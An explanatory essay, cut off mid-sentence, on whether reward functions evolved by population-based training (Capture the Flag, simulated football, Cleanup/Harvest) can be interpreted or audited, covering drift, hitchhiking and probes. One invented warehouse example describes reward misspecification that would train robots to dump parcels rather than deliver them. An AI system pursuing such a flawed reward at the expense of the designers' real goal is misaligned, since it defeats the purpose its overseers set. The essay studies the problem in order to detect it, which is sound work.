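# Can an evolved reward function be interpreted or audited after population-based training has selected it?

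## How population-based training selects a reward function, and what there is to inspect

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated warehouse, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and in most projects a person writes it.

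Population-based training (PBT) can take over part of the job of designing a reward function. Many agents train at once, each with its own version of the reward function, and altered copies of strong agents replace weak ones. "Strong" means good at some outcome that the designers measure separately, such as winning matches. The result is an evolved reward function, whose numbers come from mutation and selection rather than from a designer's choice. It may be short enough to fit on an index card, but it is less clear what a person can learn by reading it, or whether any amount of reading could justify trusting the agent, partly because it isn't obvious what the numbers describe.

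### Reward, return and value

Picture an agent in a corridor. A coin lies one step to its left and a door stands three steps to its right. Taking the coin gives a reward of 0.5, reaching the door gives 1, and either one ends the episode. The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is its policy. The return is the total reward over the episode, with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

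Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left to the coin returns 0.5 and going right to the door returns $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$ (the first of the three moves counts as $t = 0$), so a working algorithm learns a policy that goes right. With $\gamma = 0.6$, going right returns only 0.36, so the same algorithm learns to go left, although the rewards haven't changed.

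The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from each position under its policy. On the way to the door, with $\gamma = 0.9$, its values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Many algorithms train an estimate of the value function alongside the policy, because the estimate can show that a move was good long before any reward arrives.

### The PBT loop

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced PBT as a way of tuning hyperparameters, the settings (learning rate, for instance) that govern how a network trains. In one version of their reinforcement-learning experiments, with populations of 10 to 80 agents, the loop ran like this:

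1. All the agents train in parallel, each under its own settings.
2. The algorithm scores each agent by its average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. Once an agent has trained for long enough since its last change (one to ten million steps), the algorithm ranks it against the others.
4. An agent in the bottom 20% picks an agent from the top 20% at random and copies both its network and its settings.
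5. It multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and goes on training from the inherited network.

The score need not be the quantity that training increases; the 2017 paper says only that the two should correlate. The reward function itself can therefore become one of the settings. This was already partly true in those first experiments, where population-based training evolved the weight that Atari-playing agents gave to an intrinsic reward, a bonus generated by the agent rather than the game.

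The plainest formula for evolved reward weights comes from Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*. Their agents play two-a-side football in a physics simulator, and each agent's reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, r_j(s,a)$$

People wrote the reward terms $r_j$, which are simple: a goal scored, a goal conceded, speed towards the ball, and speed of the ball towards the opponents' goal. PBT sets their weights $\alpha_j$ and, in one variant, a separate discount factor for each term. Selection compares agents by their fitness, which is based on match results. An agent in the population of 32 becomes a candidate for replacement when its expected win rate against another chosen agent drops below 0.47. During training, the weight on speed towards the ball quickly lost importance relative to the other weights. The penalty for conceding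 shrank towards zero, then grew again late in the run. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents learning to score first and to defend afterwards.

PBT is still in use. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a version that comes with a simulator for training robots, and Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, apply the method to language models. Their reward functions stay fixed, but one of their benchmarks, AppWorld, clearly shows the gap between reward and fitness. In AppWorld, a model writes code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. A run that passes three of four checks earns a training reward of 0.75 but counts as a failure in the score used to decide which model the others copy.

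### Two levels of optimisation

When the reward weights evolve, the training run is an attempt at a two-level problem. Write $r_w$ for the reward function with weights $w$, and $F$ for fitness:

$$\text{inner:}\quad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_w(s_t,a_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{outer:}\quad w^* = \arg\max_{w}\; F(\pi_w)$$

The inner level searches for the policy with the highest expected return under $w$, and the outer level searches for the $w$ whose policy has the highest fitness. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) uses this form for agents that play Capture the Flag, with the probability of winning as the fitness $F$.

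The idea of selecting a reward function by fitness is older than population-based training. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the optimal reward function for a given learning agent as the one that maximises the agent's expected fitness over a distribution of environments. It adds that the form of this function need not bear any direct relationship to fitness, which matters to anyone trying to interpret it.

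PBT only approximates this scheme, because it changes the reward weights while the policy is still learning. In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) analyse the idealised limit where training is very fast compared with selection. Each choice of settings then has an "effective fitness", which is the average fitness of the networks that training under those settings tends to produce. The population's average settings move towards the fittest ones if there is a single best choice and selection is strong enough. In that limit, it makes sense to say that evolution found a good $w$.

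Real runs can be far from the limit, and a toy problem in the 2017 paper shows the consequence. The task is to bring two numbers, both starting at 0.9, down to zero. One worker trains on a score that counts only the first number, and another on a score that counts only the second. Without copying, each worker reduces only its own number and ends at about 0.4 on a true objective whose maximum is 1.2. If the weaker worker copies the better one's solution every four steps and then slightly perturbs its own training direction, the pair reaches the maximum, with most of the gain coming from the copying. A near-perfect solution can therefore be paired with a training score that omits half the problem, because the solution was inherited from a worker that had trained on that half.

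Full-size experiments support the same conclusion. Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents on DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game levels, using only PBT's final settings, and those agents did worse than the evolving population. Xu and colleagues combined their population's final settings into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it. These models beat the original baseline but did worse than the population. Neither test involved reward weights, so applying the results to evolved rewards is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since PBT handles a reward weight exactly as it handles a learning rate. An inspector who has only the last set of reward weights may be missing much of what the agent learned from. The rest is in the lineage, the chain of ancestors from which the agent inherited its network and reward weights.

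### What selection tests

When one agent copies another, it copies the network, reward weights, learning rate and everything else together, and PBT evaluates only the fitness of the whole package. Jaderberg and colleagues count it as an advantage of PBT that agents which happen to explore well spread quickly through the population, but whatever reward weights a lucky agent has will spread with it.

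A weight that makes no difference to fitness can still drift, or change without selection, because agents go on copying it and multiplying it by 1.2 or 0.8. After ten such mutations, it has a better than one-in-three chance (386 in 1,024) of being at 54% of its starting value or lower. An inspector could easily mistake that fall for evidence that a lower weight helps agents win.

The problem probably grows with the number of weights. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) reports an attempt to encourage coordinated play by adding more shaping rewards (extra terms meant to guide learning) for PBT to balance. The players did worse overall than under the standard scheme, the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly, and PBT appeared to tune the larger set of settings poorly. The paper suggests that a population of 16 may have been too small.

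Population-based training doesn't select for legibility, so a reward function that a person could paraphrase in one sentence is no more likely to be copied than an opaque one that wins equally often. The football weights are readable because they multiply readable terms that people wrote.

### Fitness, reward function, policy

An inspector therefore has three objects to examine, and they can differ more than one might expect. In an invented example, robots in a simulated warehouse carry parcels from the shelves to a delivery hatch, one at a time.

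Fitness is the number of parcels the robots deliver through the hatch per shift. The reward function has two weights, one for picking up a parcel and one for delivering it. After a long PBT run, the pickup weight is 1 and the delivery weight is near 0. This doesn't lower fitness, because a robot has to unload before it can pick up another parcel, and it can only unload at the hatch. The policy follows a yellow line on the floor, which happened to run from the shelves to the hatch in every training warehouse.

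If a rubbish chute is added next to the shelves and robots can unload there too, dropping parcels down it adds nothing to fitness. The reward function still scores it highly, because a robot that dumps its parcels can pick up more, and further training would push the robots toward dumping. The current policy ignores the chute and keeps delivering, at least until someone repaints the floor. Someone who had read only the reward function would have predicted dumping, which is wrong for the current robot but quite possibly right after further training.

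An interpretation describes what a reward function or network does and predicts its output or effects in new situations. "This function rewards pickups and ignores deliveries" qualifies because it predicts the number the function will return at the chute, and a test could prove it wrong. A printout of the weights is not an interpretation, and neither is a story that only fits the training run. The account of footballers who learn to score and then to defend would become an interpretation if it predicted, for example, that agents with the conceding penalty held at zero defend badly.

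An audit is an examination meant to support or refute a stated claim about a system before people rely on it. It has to start from a claim that can pass or fail, such as "These robots will not discard parcels in any warehouse with a second place to unload." "We examined the reward function" is not such a claim. Even a correct interpretation of the reward function does not by itself settle a claim about the policy, as the yellow line shows.

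### Why read the reward at all?

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), a study of neural networks trained to output reward, makes the main argument for examining the reward before the policy, even though the policy is what acts. It suggests that objectives may be simpler than the means of achieving them. It borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger in a strange city can't predict any of the driver's turns but knows that the car will arrive at the airport. The paper expects this gap to widen as agents become more capable, because their policies should become harder to follow while the objectives grow slowly or not at all. It also argues that examining the reward directly can show whether a trained agent failed because the reward was wrong or because the training fell short, which watching the agent often won't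 reveal.

This fits a long-standing view of reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* describes the "reward hypothesis" as a background assumption of the field. The hypothesis is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

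The argument applies only partly to evolved rewards. Michaud and colleagues have in mind networks that stand in for human wishes nobody managed to write down, whereas under PBT someone did write down the objective, as the fitness measure. In the driving analogy, winning the match corresponds to "get to the airport". The evolved weights sit somewhere between that destination and the individual turns, and they could be as messy as a set of driving directions. They are also not unique, since doubling every weight changes no preference between policies. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

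A more basic doubt is whether a reward function describes an objective at all. Alex Turner argues in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that it usually doesn't. On Turner's account, a reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines in the network recognise trash and go after it, rather than stating how good it is to have the trash put away. An evolved reward weight would then set how strongly training reinforces a behaviour, not how much the outcome is valued, and selection would have kept it because agents trained with it did well. Evolved rewards seem to fit this view well, because the optimal reward in Singh and colleagues' sense need not resemble fitness at all.

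According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Much may depend on the algorithm. *Reward Function Design* points out that agents that plan with a learned value function use that function rather than the reward itself, and that the two will diverge in situations unlike training. On either view, knowing the pickup weight in the warehouse example helps to forecast what further training would reinforce. The dispute is over whether the weight also describes anything that the trained robot is pursuing.

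## Thirteen evolved reward weights in Capture the Flag

The evolved reward function in DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents should be easy to understand by reading it. It is a table that assigns a number to each of thirteen game events, which have names like "I captured the flag". Because the table is short and its entries are readable, any failure to understand the function by inspection would need another explanation.

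The agents play a modified version of *Quake III Arena*, a first-person shooter, in teams of two on randomly generated maps. A player captures the opponents' flag by touching it to pick it up and carrying it back to their own team's flag, which must be at its base. Players can also tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

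Jaderberg and colleagues (2018 preprint; *Science*, 2019) trained 30 agents in parallel, each for about 450,000 games. Each player takes 4,500 actions in a match, and agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. The event rewards in the table give agents feedback during the match.

### The table and the rules for changing it

The table below lists the thirteen events, the sign the designers gave each one, and Quake's default points for it. Jaderberg and colleagues used the default points as a hand-written reward for comparison.

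| Event | Sign | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| I captured the flag | + | 6 |
| Teammate captured the flag | + | 5 |
| I tagged an opponent who had the flag | + | 2 |
| I tagged an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| I picked up the flag | + | 1 |
| I returned the flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate picked up the flag | + | 0 |
| Teammate returned the flag | + | 0 |
| Opponents captured the flag | − | 0 |
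| Opponents picked up the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents returned the flag | − | 0 |
| I was tagged with the flag | − | 0 |
| I was tagged without the flag | − | 0 |

Each agent started with weights whose sizes were drawn log-uniformly between 0.1 and 10. The researchers fixed the signs, and every later mutation multiplied a weight by a positive number, so no weight could change sign or reach zero. The final agents' penalty for opponents' captures therefore came from the researchers, and evolution could change only its size.

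During training, the algorithm periodically compared two agents from the population. It used their Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess, to estimate how often a team of copies of one agent would beat a team of copies of the other. If the estimate fell below 70%, the losing agent copied the better agent's network, reward table and other settings. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the agent had to play 1,000 games before it could change again. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey that cites the *Science* article, gives the same three percentages.

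The 70% rule is ambiguous. Read literally, it would make almost every comparison end in copying, because two equally good agents each have a 50% chance of winning. It may instead mean that copying happens only when one agent beats the other at least 70% of the time. By the preprint's rating formula, that requires a gap of about 74 Elo points, which would be much rarer in a population of similar skill. Which reading is correct affects how many mutations a lineage collects, and so how much its weights can change by luck.

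Evolving the reward table seems to have helped. Jaderberg and colleagues compared two populations with the same kind of network, one using the Quake points and the other using evolved weights. In "fetch", a version of the game with no opponents, pairs from the Quake-points population captured 14 flags per match and pairs from the evolved population captured 23. This is evidence that the evolved table helped as a whole, but it doesn't show which weights mattered. The evolved agents also started with non-zero weights on seven events that Quake doesn't reward, so some of the gain could come from rewarding more events, regardless of how the weights later changed. A population with random weights that never evolved would have helped to settle this, but the preprint doesn't include that comparison.

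### What the published curves suggest

The preprint describes how three of the thirteen weights changed during training. Early on, the weight for picking up the opponents' flag is large. Later it shrinks, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for opponents' captures both grow by a factor of two. (The table has two tagging events, and the description doesn't distinguish them.)

A natural interpretation is that agents need different rewards as they learn. Beginners would need encouragement to touch the flag at all. Once they could do that reliably, more of the remaining gains would come from stopping the other team, so selection would shift the reward towards defence.

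The agents' behaviour roughly fits this account. Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded games into two-second clips, described each clip by features such as who was in which room, and used an algorithm to sort the clips into 32 clusters without predefined categories. One cluster was waiting in the opponents' base, which the agents discovered early. Another was following a teammate, which became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base came back towards the end, which the researchers describe in the preprint as "in line with the agent's increased internal penalty".

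That match between weight and behaviour is the best published support for the natural reading, but it is weaker than it looks. The 32 clusters and 13 weights form 416 possible pairs, and in a single run the weight and cluster in some pairs are bound to rise together. The opponents were also learning to steal flags more effectively, which would have made defending worthwhile under many different sets of reward weights, including one with a constant penalty.

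In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's own summary of the *Science* article, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) go further and describe the evolved rewards as letting agents "generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag". If that is right, the changing weights record a change in what the agents were pursuing. But it seems worth asking whether the changes in the weights mean anything before asking whether the weights are goals.

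### How far the weights would move by luck

The preprint doesn't estimate how far the reward weights would drift if selection had no effect on them, but its mutation rule provides enough information to calculate this.

A lineage goes through at most one mutation step per 1,000 games, so at most 450 in the whole run. At each step, a given weight has a 5% chance of changing, which makes 22.5 changes on average. On a logarithmic scale, each change adds either $\ln 1.2 = 0.182$ or $\ln 0.8 = -0.223$. If the two are equally likely, the logarithm of the weight after $n$ steps has moved by an amount with

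$$\text{mean} = 0.05\,n \times \frac{0.182 - 0.223}{2} \approx -0.0010\,n$$

$$\text{variance} \approx 0.05\,n \times \frac{0.182^2 + 0.223^2}{2} \approx 0.0021\,n$$

For $n = 450$, the mean is −0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.97. Doubling a weight takes a move of +0.69 and halving it a move of −0.69, so neither is unusual. Adding up the possible combinations of rises and falls gives about an 11% chance that a weight at least doubles and a 40% chance that it at least halves. So without selection, about half the weights would still change by a factor of two or more.

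The calculation assumes that weights mutate independently and that 450 steps happen. That is surely too many steps, because only the agent that copies gets a mutated table. The agent it copies from keeps its own, so a lineage that runs through strong agents picks up fewer changes. With 225 steps, about a third of the weights would change by a factor of two. With 100 steps, each weight would have a 3% chance of doubling and an 11% chance of halving, or about 14% in total.

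Two of the three published weights doubled, but any of the thirteen weights could have done so. Under pure drift, the chance that at least two of thirteen double is about 45% with 450 steps and about 7% with 100 steps. Which estimate is closer depends on how many times the ancestors of the final agents copied another agent, which the preprint doesn't report.

The mutation rule also tends to shrink unselected weights, because a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves a weight at 96% of where it started. Of the three curves, the declining weight on flag pick-ups is therefore weaker evidence of selection than the two doublings. However, the preprint plots "relative" magnitudes. If that means relative to the agent's other weights, the downward bias cancels out, but the noise increases because both parts of the ratio drift. After 450 steps, the ratio between two unselected weights would change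 by a factor of two or more about 60% of the time.

The final weights may also partly reflect the luck of the initial draw. In the 2017 experiments for which Jaderberg and colleagues published full family trees, every final agent descended from the same initial agent. If something similar happened in Capture the Flag, all 30 final tables are modified copies of one random table. Two random draws from the starting range differ by a factor of two or more 72% of the time, so a weight could appear to rise or fall early in training just because one founder's descendants took over. Agreement among the 30 agents would also be weak evidence that selection favored particular weights, since the agents would have inherited similar weights from their common ancestor.

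None of this shows that the weights did drift, and it would be a little surprising if selection had no effect on something as important as the reward for tagging. In a separate test against scripted bots, the researchers discarded some of the agents' successful tags. Lowering tagging accuracy from 80% to 40% in this way cut the agents' win rate from about 100% to 90%. So tagging well helps agents win, and a reward that encourages it could plausibly help too. But this argument relies only on how the game works, so someone could have made it without seeing the evolved weights.

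### What would separate selection from drift

Repeating the run would help distinguish selection from drift, because a weight under selection should move in the same direction each time. The number of runs needed depends on which result would count as evidence. Under drift alone, three runs would agree on whether a weight rose or fell about a third of the time, so agreement on direction is almost no evidence of selection. If the tagging weight at least doubled in all three runs, the evidence would be much stronger, because drift over 450 steps would produce that result about once in 700 sets of three runs.

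Liu and colleagues did something like this for their simulated football players. They repeated one experiment with three random seeds and reasoned that a setting with little effect on performance should evolve less consistently, because selection would act on the other settings. The learning rate of the critic, which estimates value, and the bonus for random exploration both evolved consistently. They concluded that performance depended more on the critic's learning rate than on the policy's. They don't extend the comparison to the reward weights in their discussion, though the same three runs could have shown whether those weights were worth interpreting.

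A more direct test would be to stop the population at 300,000 games, reset half the agents' tagging weight to its early value, and train the two halves separately before they play each other. If the half that kept the higher weight wins more, the increase was helping agents win, at least at that stage and with those networks.

As an easier check, the designers could also add a fourteenth weight for an event that never happens, like a neutral marker in genetics. Agents would copy and mutate it along with the others, but it couldn't affect anyone's reward. Its movement would show how much change to expect from drift, founder effects and lucky copying in that run. Several such dummy weights would give an inspector a baseline for judging the real weights' curves.

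### Weights that travel with a good network

A reward weight that spreads rapidly through the population may have contributed nothing to the winning agent's success, because it is copied along with the rest of that agent. Biologists call this hitchhiking. On a plot of the population's weights, it would look like strong selection, because the change is fast and nearly all the agents share it.

How often this happens depends on how much of an agent's success comes from its network and how much from its settings. Some evidence comes from 2017, when Jaderberg and colleagues ran versions of PBT in which agents copied only networks or only settings. On one memory task, agents scored 42.6 without any copying, 53.2 with full PBT, and 56.0 when they copied networks alone. Evolving the settings therefore didn't visibly improve the score, although under full PBT some settings would still have spread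 through the population and produced curves for people to interpret. Results differed on the other levels. In a maze, for instance, full PBT scored 96.1, while copying networks alone scored 74.2, which was worse than no copying at all. The settings in these experiments were learning rates and similar values, not reward weights, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison for the thirteen reward weights in Capture the Flag.

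In the football study, a losing player always copied the winner's network, but for each setting it had an even chance of taking the winner's value or keeping its own. A reward weight could therefore be separated from the network it arose with, and its survival would then depend on how well it worked with other networks. This makes hitchhiking less likely but not impossible, since the loser still copies about half of the winner's reward weights each time.

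Reward weights could still drift considerably in the football study. Players became eligible for a change at most once every 400 million training frames, after an initial two billion. The teams in the final tournament had trained for 50 billion frames, so a lineage had at most 120 opportunities to mutate. Each opportunity gave each weight a 10% chance of changing by 20%, for an average of at most 12 changes per weight. By the same arithmetic as before, about a third of football weights that were not under selection would change by a factor of two or more.

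### Events that come in chains

Even if all of these tests showed that selection had pushed the pick-up weight down, that would not by itself show that the agents' reward had come to place less value on reaching the flag. A player must pick up a flag to capture it, so the reward for a capture also rewards the pick-up.

A higher capture weight can offset a lower pick-up weight. Capture the Flag agents take 15 actions a second and discount later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per action. If carrying the flag home takes ten seconds, the capture reward counts for $0.99^{150} \approx 0.22$ of its full size at the moment of the pick-up. With Quake's default points, 1 for the pick-up and 6 for the capture, a successful run is worth $1 + 0.22 \times 6 \approx 2.3$ at that moment. Halving the pick-up weight to 0.5 and raising the capture weight to 8.3 keeps the run's value at about 2.3, so the total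 incentive to go and get the flag is the same.

The two tables aren't fully equivalent. If an opponent tags the carrier before the capture, the agent keeps the pick-up reward but misses the capture reward, so the second table rewards failed runs less and careful ones more. Potential shaping, a way of adding reward terms that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, makes this kind of trade-off an exact equivalence. A sensible interpretation would describe the reward for whole sequences of play, such as a completed run, a run that ends in a tag, or an exchange in which both teams steal a flag. An inspector needs all thirteen weights to do this, but the published account covers only three.

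A large weight on a rare event may contribute less to an agent's return than a small weight on an event that happens every few seconds. Liu and colleagues could observe this in football because one version of their agents estimated the value of each reward term separately. The weights stayed the same throughout the match, but the terms that made up most of the expected return changed. Early on, they were the terms for chasing the ball and moving it towards the goal. Once one team had a clear advantage, they were the terms for scoring and conceding.

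Football also shows why single weights can mislead. The penalty for conceding a goal evolved towards zero in the first part of training, whereas the corresponding penalty in Capture the Flag, for opponents' captures, doubled. These weights are weak evidence of how strongly players in each game were motivated to avoid conceding, because the penalty has a different effect in each. A football match in that study ended as soon as either team scored. A team that conceded had lost its only chance of a goal, so the reward for scoring already gave players a reason to defend. The penalty mainly changed how a defeat compared with a goalless draw. In Capture the Flag, the match continues after a capture, and a team that concedes one can still score several.

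Even multiplying every reward weight by the same number has an effect in this system, though it wouldn't change the preference between policies if the agents maximised reward alone. The Capture the Flag agents' training objective also included a term that kept a fast and a slow part of the network in agreement, and another that encouraged varied actions. Doubling all the rewards halves the relative weight of those terms. PBT was adjusting the weights on these terms at the same time, so a general rise in the reward weights might only be making up for a change elsewhere in the agent's settings.

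### A schedule of rewards

An auditor who had all thirteen final weights, and proof that selection had set each one, would still not have the reward function that trained the agent, because the weights changed during training. According to the published account, the agent's ancestors learned basic flag-running while the weight on flag pick-ups was large, and that weight had fallen by the end. They also did much of their tagging practice before the tagging weight had finished doubling.

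Each of the thirteen weights has a 95% chance of surviving a mutation step unchanged, so the whole table survives with probability $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$. In a lineage that mutated every 1,000 games, a particular table would last about 2,000 games on average, less than half a percent of the training run. Such a lineage could have more than 200 different tables between the first ancestor and the final agent. With fewer copying events, each table would last longer, but the final one would still be in use only at the end of training.

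An audit should therefore examine the whole schedule, meaning the sequence of tables along the lineage and the number of games the ancestors played under each. Saving it would take very little storage, since each change adds only thirteen numbers and a date. The preprint's curves show part of this schedule. A new agent trained only on the final table would probably do worse, as agents did with PBT's other final settings, perhaps because a table suited to expert players gives a beginner too few rewards to learn from.

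This also limits what the final table can predict. It may be a fair guide to how the agent would change over another few thousand games of training, because those weights would be shaping it. It is a poorer guide to habits the agent picked up long before. A routine that formed under an old table can persist if nothing in the new table penalizes it, and nobody could find its origin by reading the thirteen final weights.

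### Looking inside the agents

The agents' trained networks may show what they are pursuing even if the table can't. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each one about five moments from the recent past to the near future, which made 200 features. For each feature they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the answer from the network's internal activity. The probes used 4.5 million game situations.

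Many of the probes worked well. One that detected when both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, compared with 70% for an agent that had trained by playing copies of itself with Quake's points as reward. The agents learned about their own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and their teammate's situation.

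Some of this knowledge ended up in individual neurons. The researchers found four cases in the main agent where applying a single threshold to one neuron's activation gave the correct answer to a question more than 97% of the time. One of these neurons was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information was spread across the network after 45,000 games, and a single neuron encoded it by about 200,000 games.

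This is good evidence that the network keeps track of the flags, but much weaker evidence about its goals. Any competent player needs to know where the flags are, whether its reward comes from pick-ups, captures, tags or victories, so the same neuron could easily have appeared under very different reward weights. The probes are also correlational, so they show that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it or for what purpose.

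The value estimate seems a more promising place to look, because it is trained to predict the agent's own evolved reward. Jaderberg and colleagues measured which pixels affected it most and found it sensitive to the flag, other players and parts of the on-screen display, depending on the situation. This narrows down which parts of the screen the agent associates with future reward, but it doesn't show whether a visible flag raises the estimate because of the pick-up, the capture or the win that may follow.

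Liu and colleagues came closer to a causal test with their football-playing agents. They replaced part of what an agent could see, such as its teammate's position, with other plausible values and measured how much its choice of actions changed. The ball's position mattered most. The teammate's position came to matter more than any single opponent's, which suggests that the agents had begun to coordinate. The test shows what the policy depends on, but it might well give similar scores to an agent whose goal is to win and one that merely has a habit of kicking towards teammates.

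### What two professional testers found

Two professional games testers who never saw the reward table may have carried out the most revealing inspection of the Capture the Flag agents. Jaderberg and colleagues asked them to find weaknesses by playing as a team against a fixed pair of agents. In the first trial, they played on a single complex map that the agents hadn't trained on. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and they communicated constantly to capture flags while staying out of the agents' way.

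The trick stopped working on maps that changed every game. Even after twelve hours, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. Jaderberg and colleagues later trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, comparable to human reaction times. The testers won 30% of games against these agents, so quick reflexes were evidently not the agents' only advantage.

The agents' preferred routes are a feature of their policy that no one could have found by reading the reward function, because none of its thirteen events specifies a route. Probes might have found them if someone had thought to look for them. The testers found them because they were looking for anything that would beat the agents.

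But they weren't testing goals, and their results provide little evidence about them. In an ordinary match, picking up flags, capturing them, tagging opponents and winning all go together, so an agent pursuing any of these would behave in much the same way. The fetch test separates them slightly. With no opponents, a team is certain to win after its first capture, but the full agents still captured 37 flags per match on average. (Agents trained only on fetch captured 44.) This is weak evidence against the idea that the full agents pursue only victory, because they had always trained against opponents, and against opponents another capture nearly always helps. It also doesn't show whether the agents are drawn to the pick-up, the capture, or simply a well-practised run between two bases. Finding out would require matches that separate these, such as matches on a map where agents can reach the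 opponents' flag but can never get it home.

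## Small reward networks evolved for cooperation

In Capture the Flag, each of the thirteen evolved numbers corresponded to a named event. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) instead evolved a reward function that was a neural network with 14 parameters. The network is small, but its parameters are hard to interpret individually because the effect of each depends on the others.

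### Two games in which selfish learners do badly

Five players share a grid for 1,000 steps and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. They can also fine each other. The player who issues a fine loses 1 point, and the target loses 50.

In the first game, Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate river is clean enough. They stop growing once waste covers 40% of the river, and every game starts with too much waste for them to grow (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*). Somebody has to leave the field to clean the river, but cleaning earns nothing, and the new apples go to whoever is in the field.

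In the second game, Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple if at least three others are within two squares, a 0.5% chance if there is one, and no chance if there are none. A player who picks the last apple in a patch gets the full point for it, but all five players lose the apples that would have grown there.

Agents that train only on their own points do badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. With ordinary population-based training, Wang and colleagues' groups scored a total of 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, where 400 is what a group gets by stripping the map as fast as it can. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents on a game similar to Harvest and found that groups of two to four sustained the apple supply in all five runs, while groups of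 five to seven destroyed it. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), agents built on current frontier models cleaned the river at first, then increasingly left the work to others over successive trials.

### The network and its inputs

Wang and colleagues gave each agent a second source of reward, added to its apples and fines:

$$u = v_1\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{f} + b_1) + v_2\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_2\cdot\mathbf{f} + b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \max(0, x)$$

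The vector $\mathbf{f}$ holds five features, one per player, with the agent's own always first. Each of the two hidden units takes a weighted sum of the features, adds a bias $b$, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The output weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ then combine the two units. The network therefore has ten input weights, two biases and two output weights.

In the more successful version, a feature is a fading record of a player's points. It shrinks by 2.5% per step and rises by 1 with each apple, so a player who eats an apple every ten steps has a feature of about 4. Fines count too, and one fine lowers the target's feature by 50. (A second version used each player's predicted future points instead. It scored lower and was less stable.)

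Mutation added or subtracted 0.1, so unlike the weights in Capture the Flag, these parameters could cross zero and change sign.

### Individual and shared networks

In one set of experiments, each agent had its own reward network, which evolved according to that agent's points. In another, the reward networks formed a separate population, and all five players in a game shared one network. These networks were selected based on the group's total points, while the agents' policies still competed on individual points.

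Wang and colleagues also varied who played with whom. Partners were either random or similar in how cooperative they had recently been.

| Reward network | Partners | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | Similar | No better | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual | Similar | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | About 275 | About 750 |

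The last row is approximate. Wang and colleagues report that shared networks did as well as a hand-written reward from Hughes and colleagues. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports scores of 275 and 750 for that reward.

Individual networks probably fail with random partners because selection removes the generous ones. An agent whose reward makes it clean the river raises the other players' points but loses some of its own. When all players share a network, none has a more selfish reward than another, and the network spreads if the group does well. An inspector would need to know which selection rule was used before examining the network, since the same 14 parameters evolved towards selfishness under one rule and cooperation under the other.

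### How Wang and colleagues read the weights

The evolved shared networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended up close to zero, while in Harvest both were large and had opposite signs. The biases followed a similar pattern.

Wang and colleagues concluded that Cleanup needed only a simple reward, in which agents were rewarded when other players were. They suggested that Harvest may have needed a more complex one to keep players from over-exploiting the apples. The input weights were arbitrary but positive, which they attributed to random matchmaking because it put little selection pressure on those weights to specialise.

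That explanation covers only some of the input weights. Random matchmaking makes the four slots for other players interchangeable, so there is no selective advantage in weighting the third differently from the fourth. But the first slot always holds the agent's own record, so selection could act on its weight. Selection could also act on the combined weight of the other four, which sets how much the agent gains when the rest of the group eats.

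All ten weights are also positive, which would happen in about one in a thousand networks if chance alone set the signs. Either the weights started out positive or selection kept them that way, but the paper doesn't give the starting values needed to tell which.

### The same reward from different weights

The reading of Cleanup depends on an output weight being close to zero, but the size of an output weight means little without the input weights behind it. For any positive number $c$,

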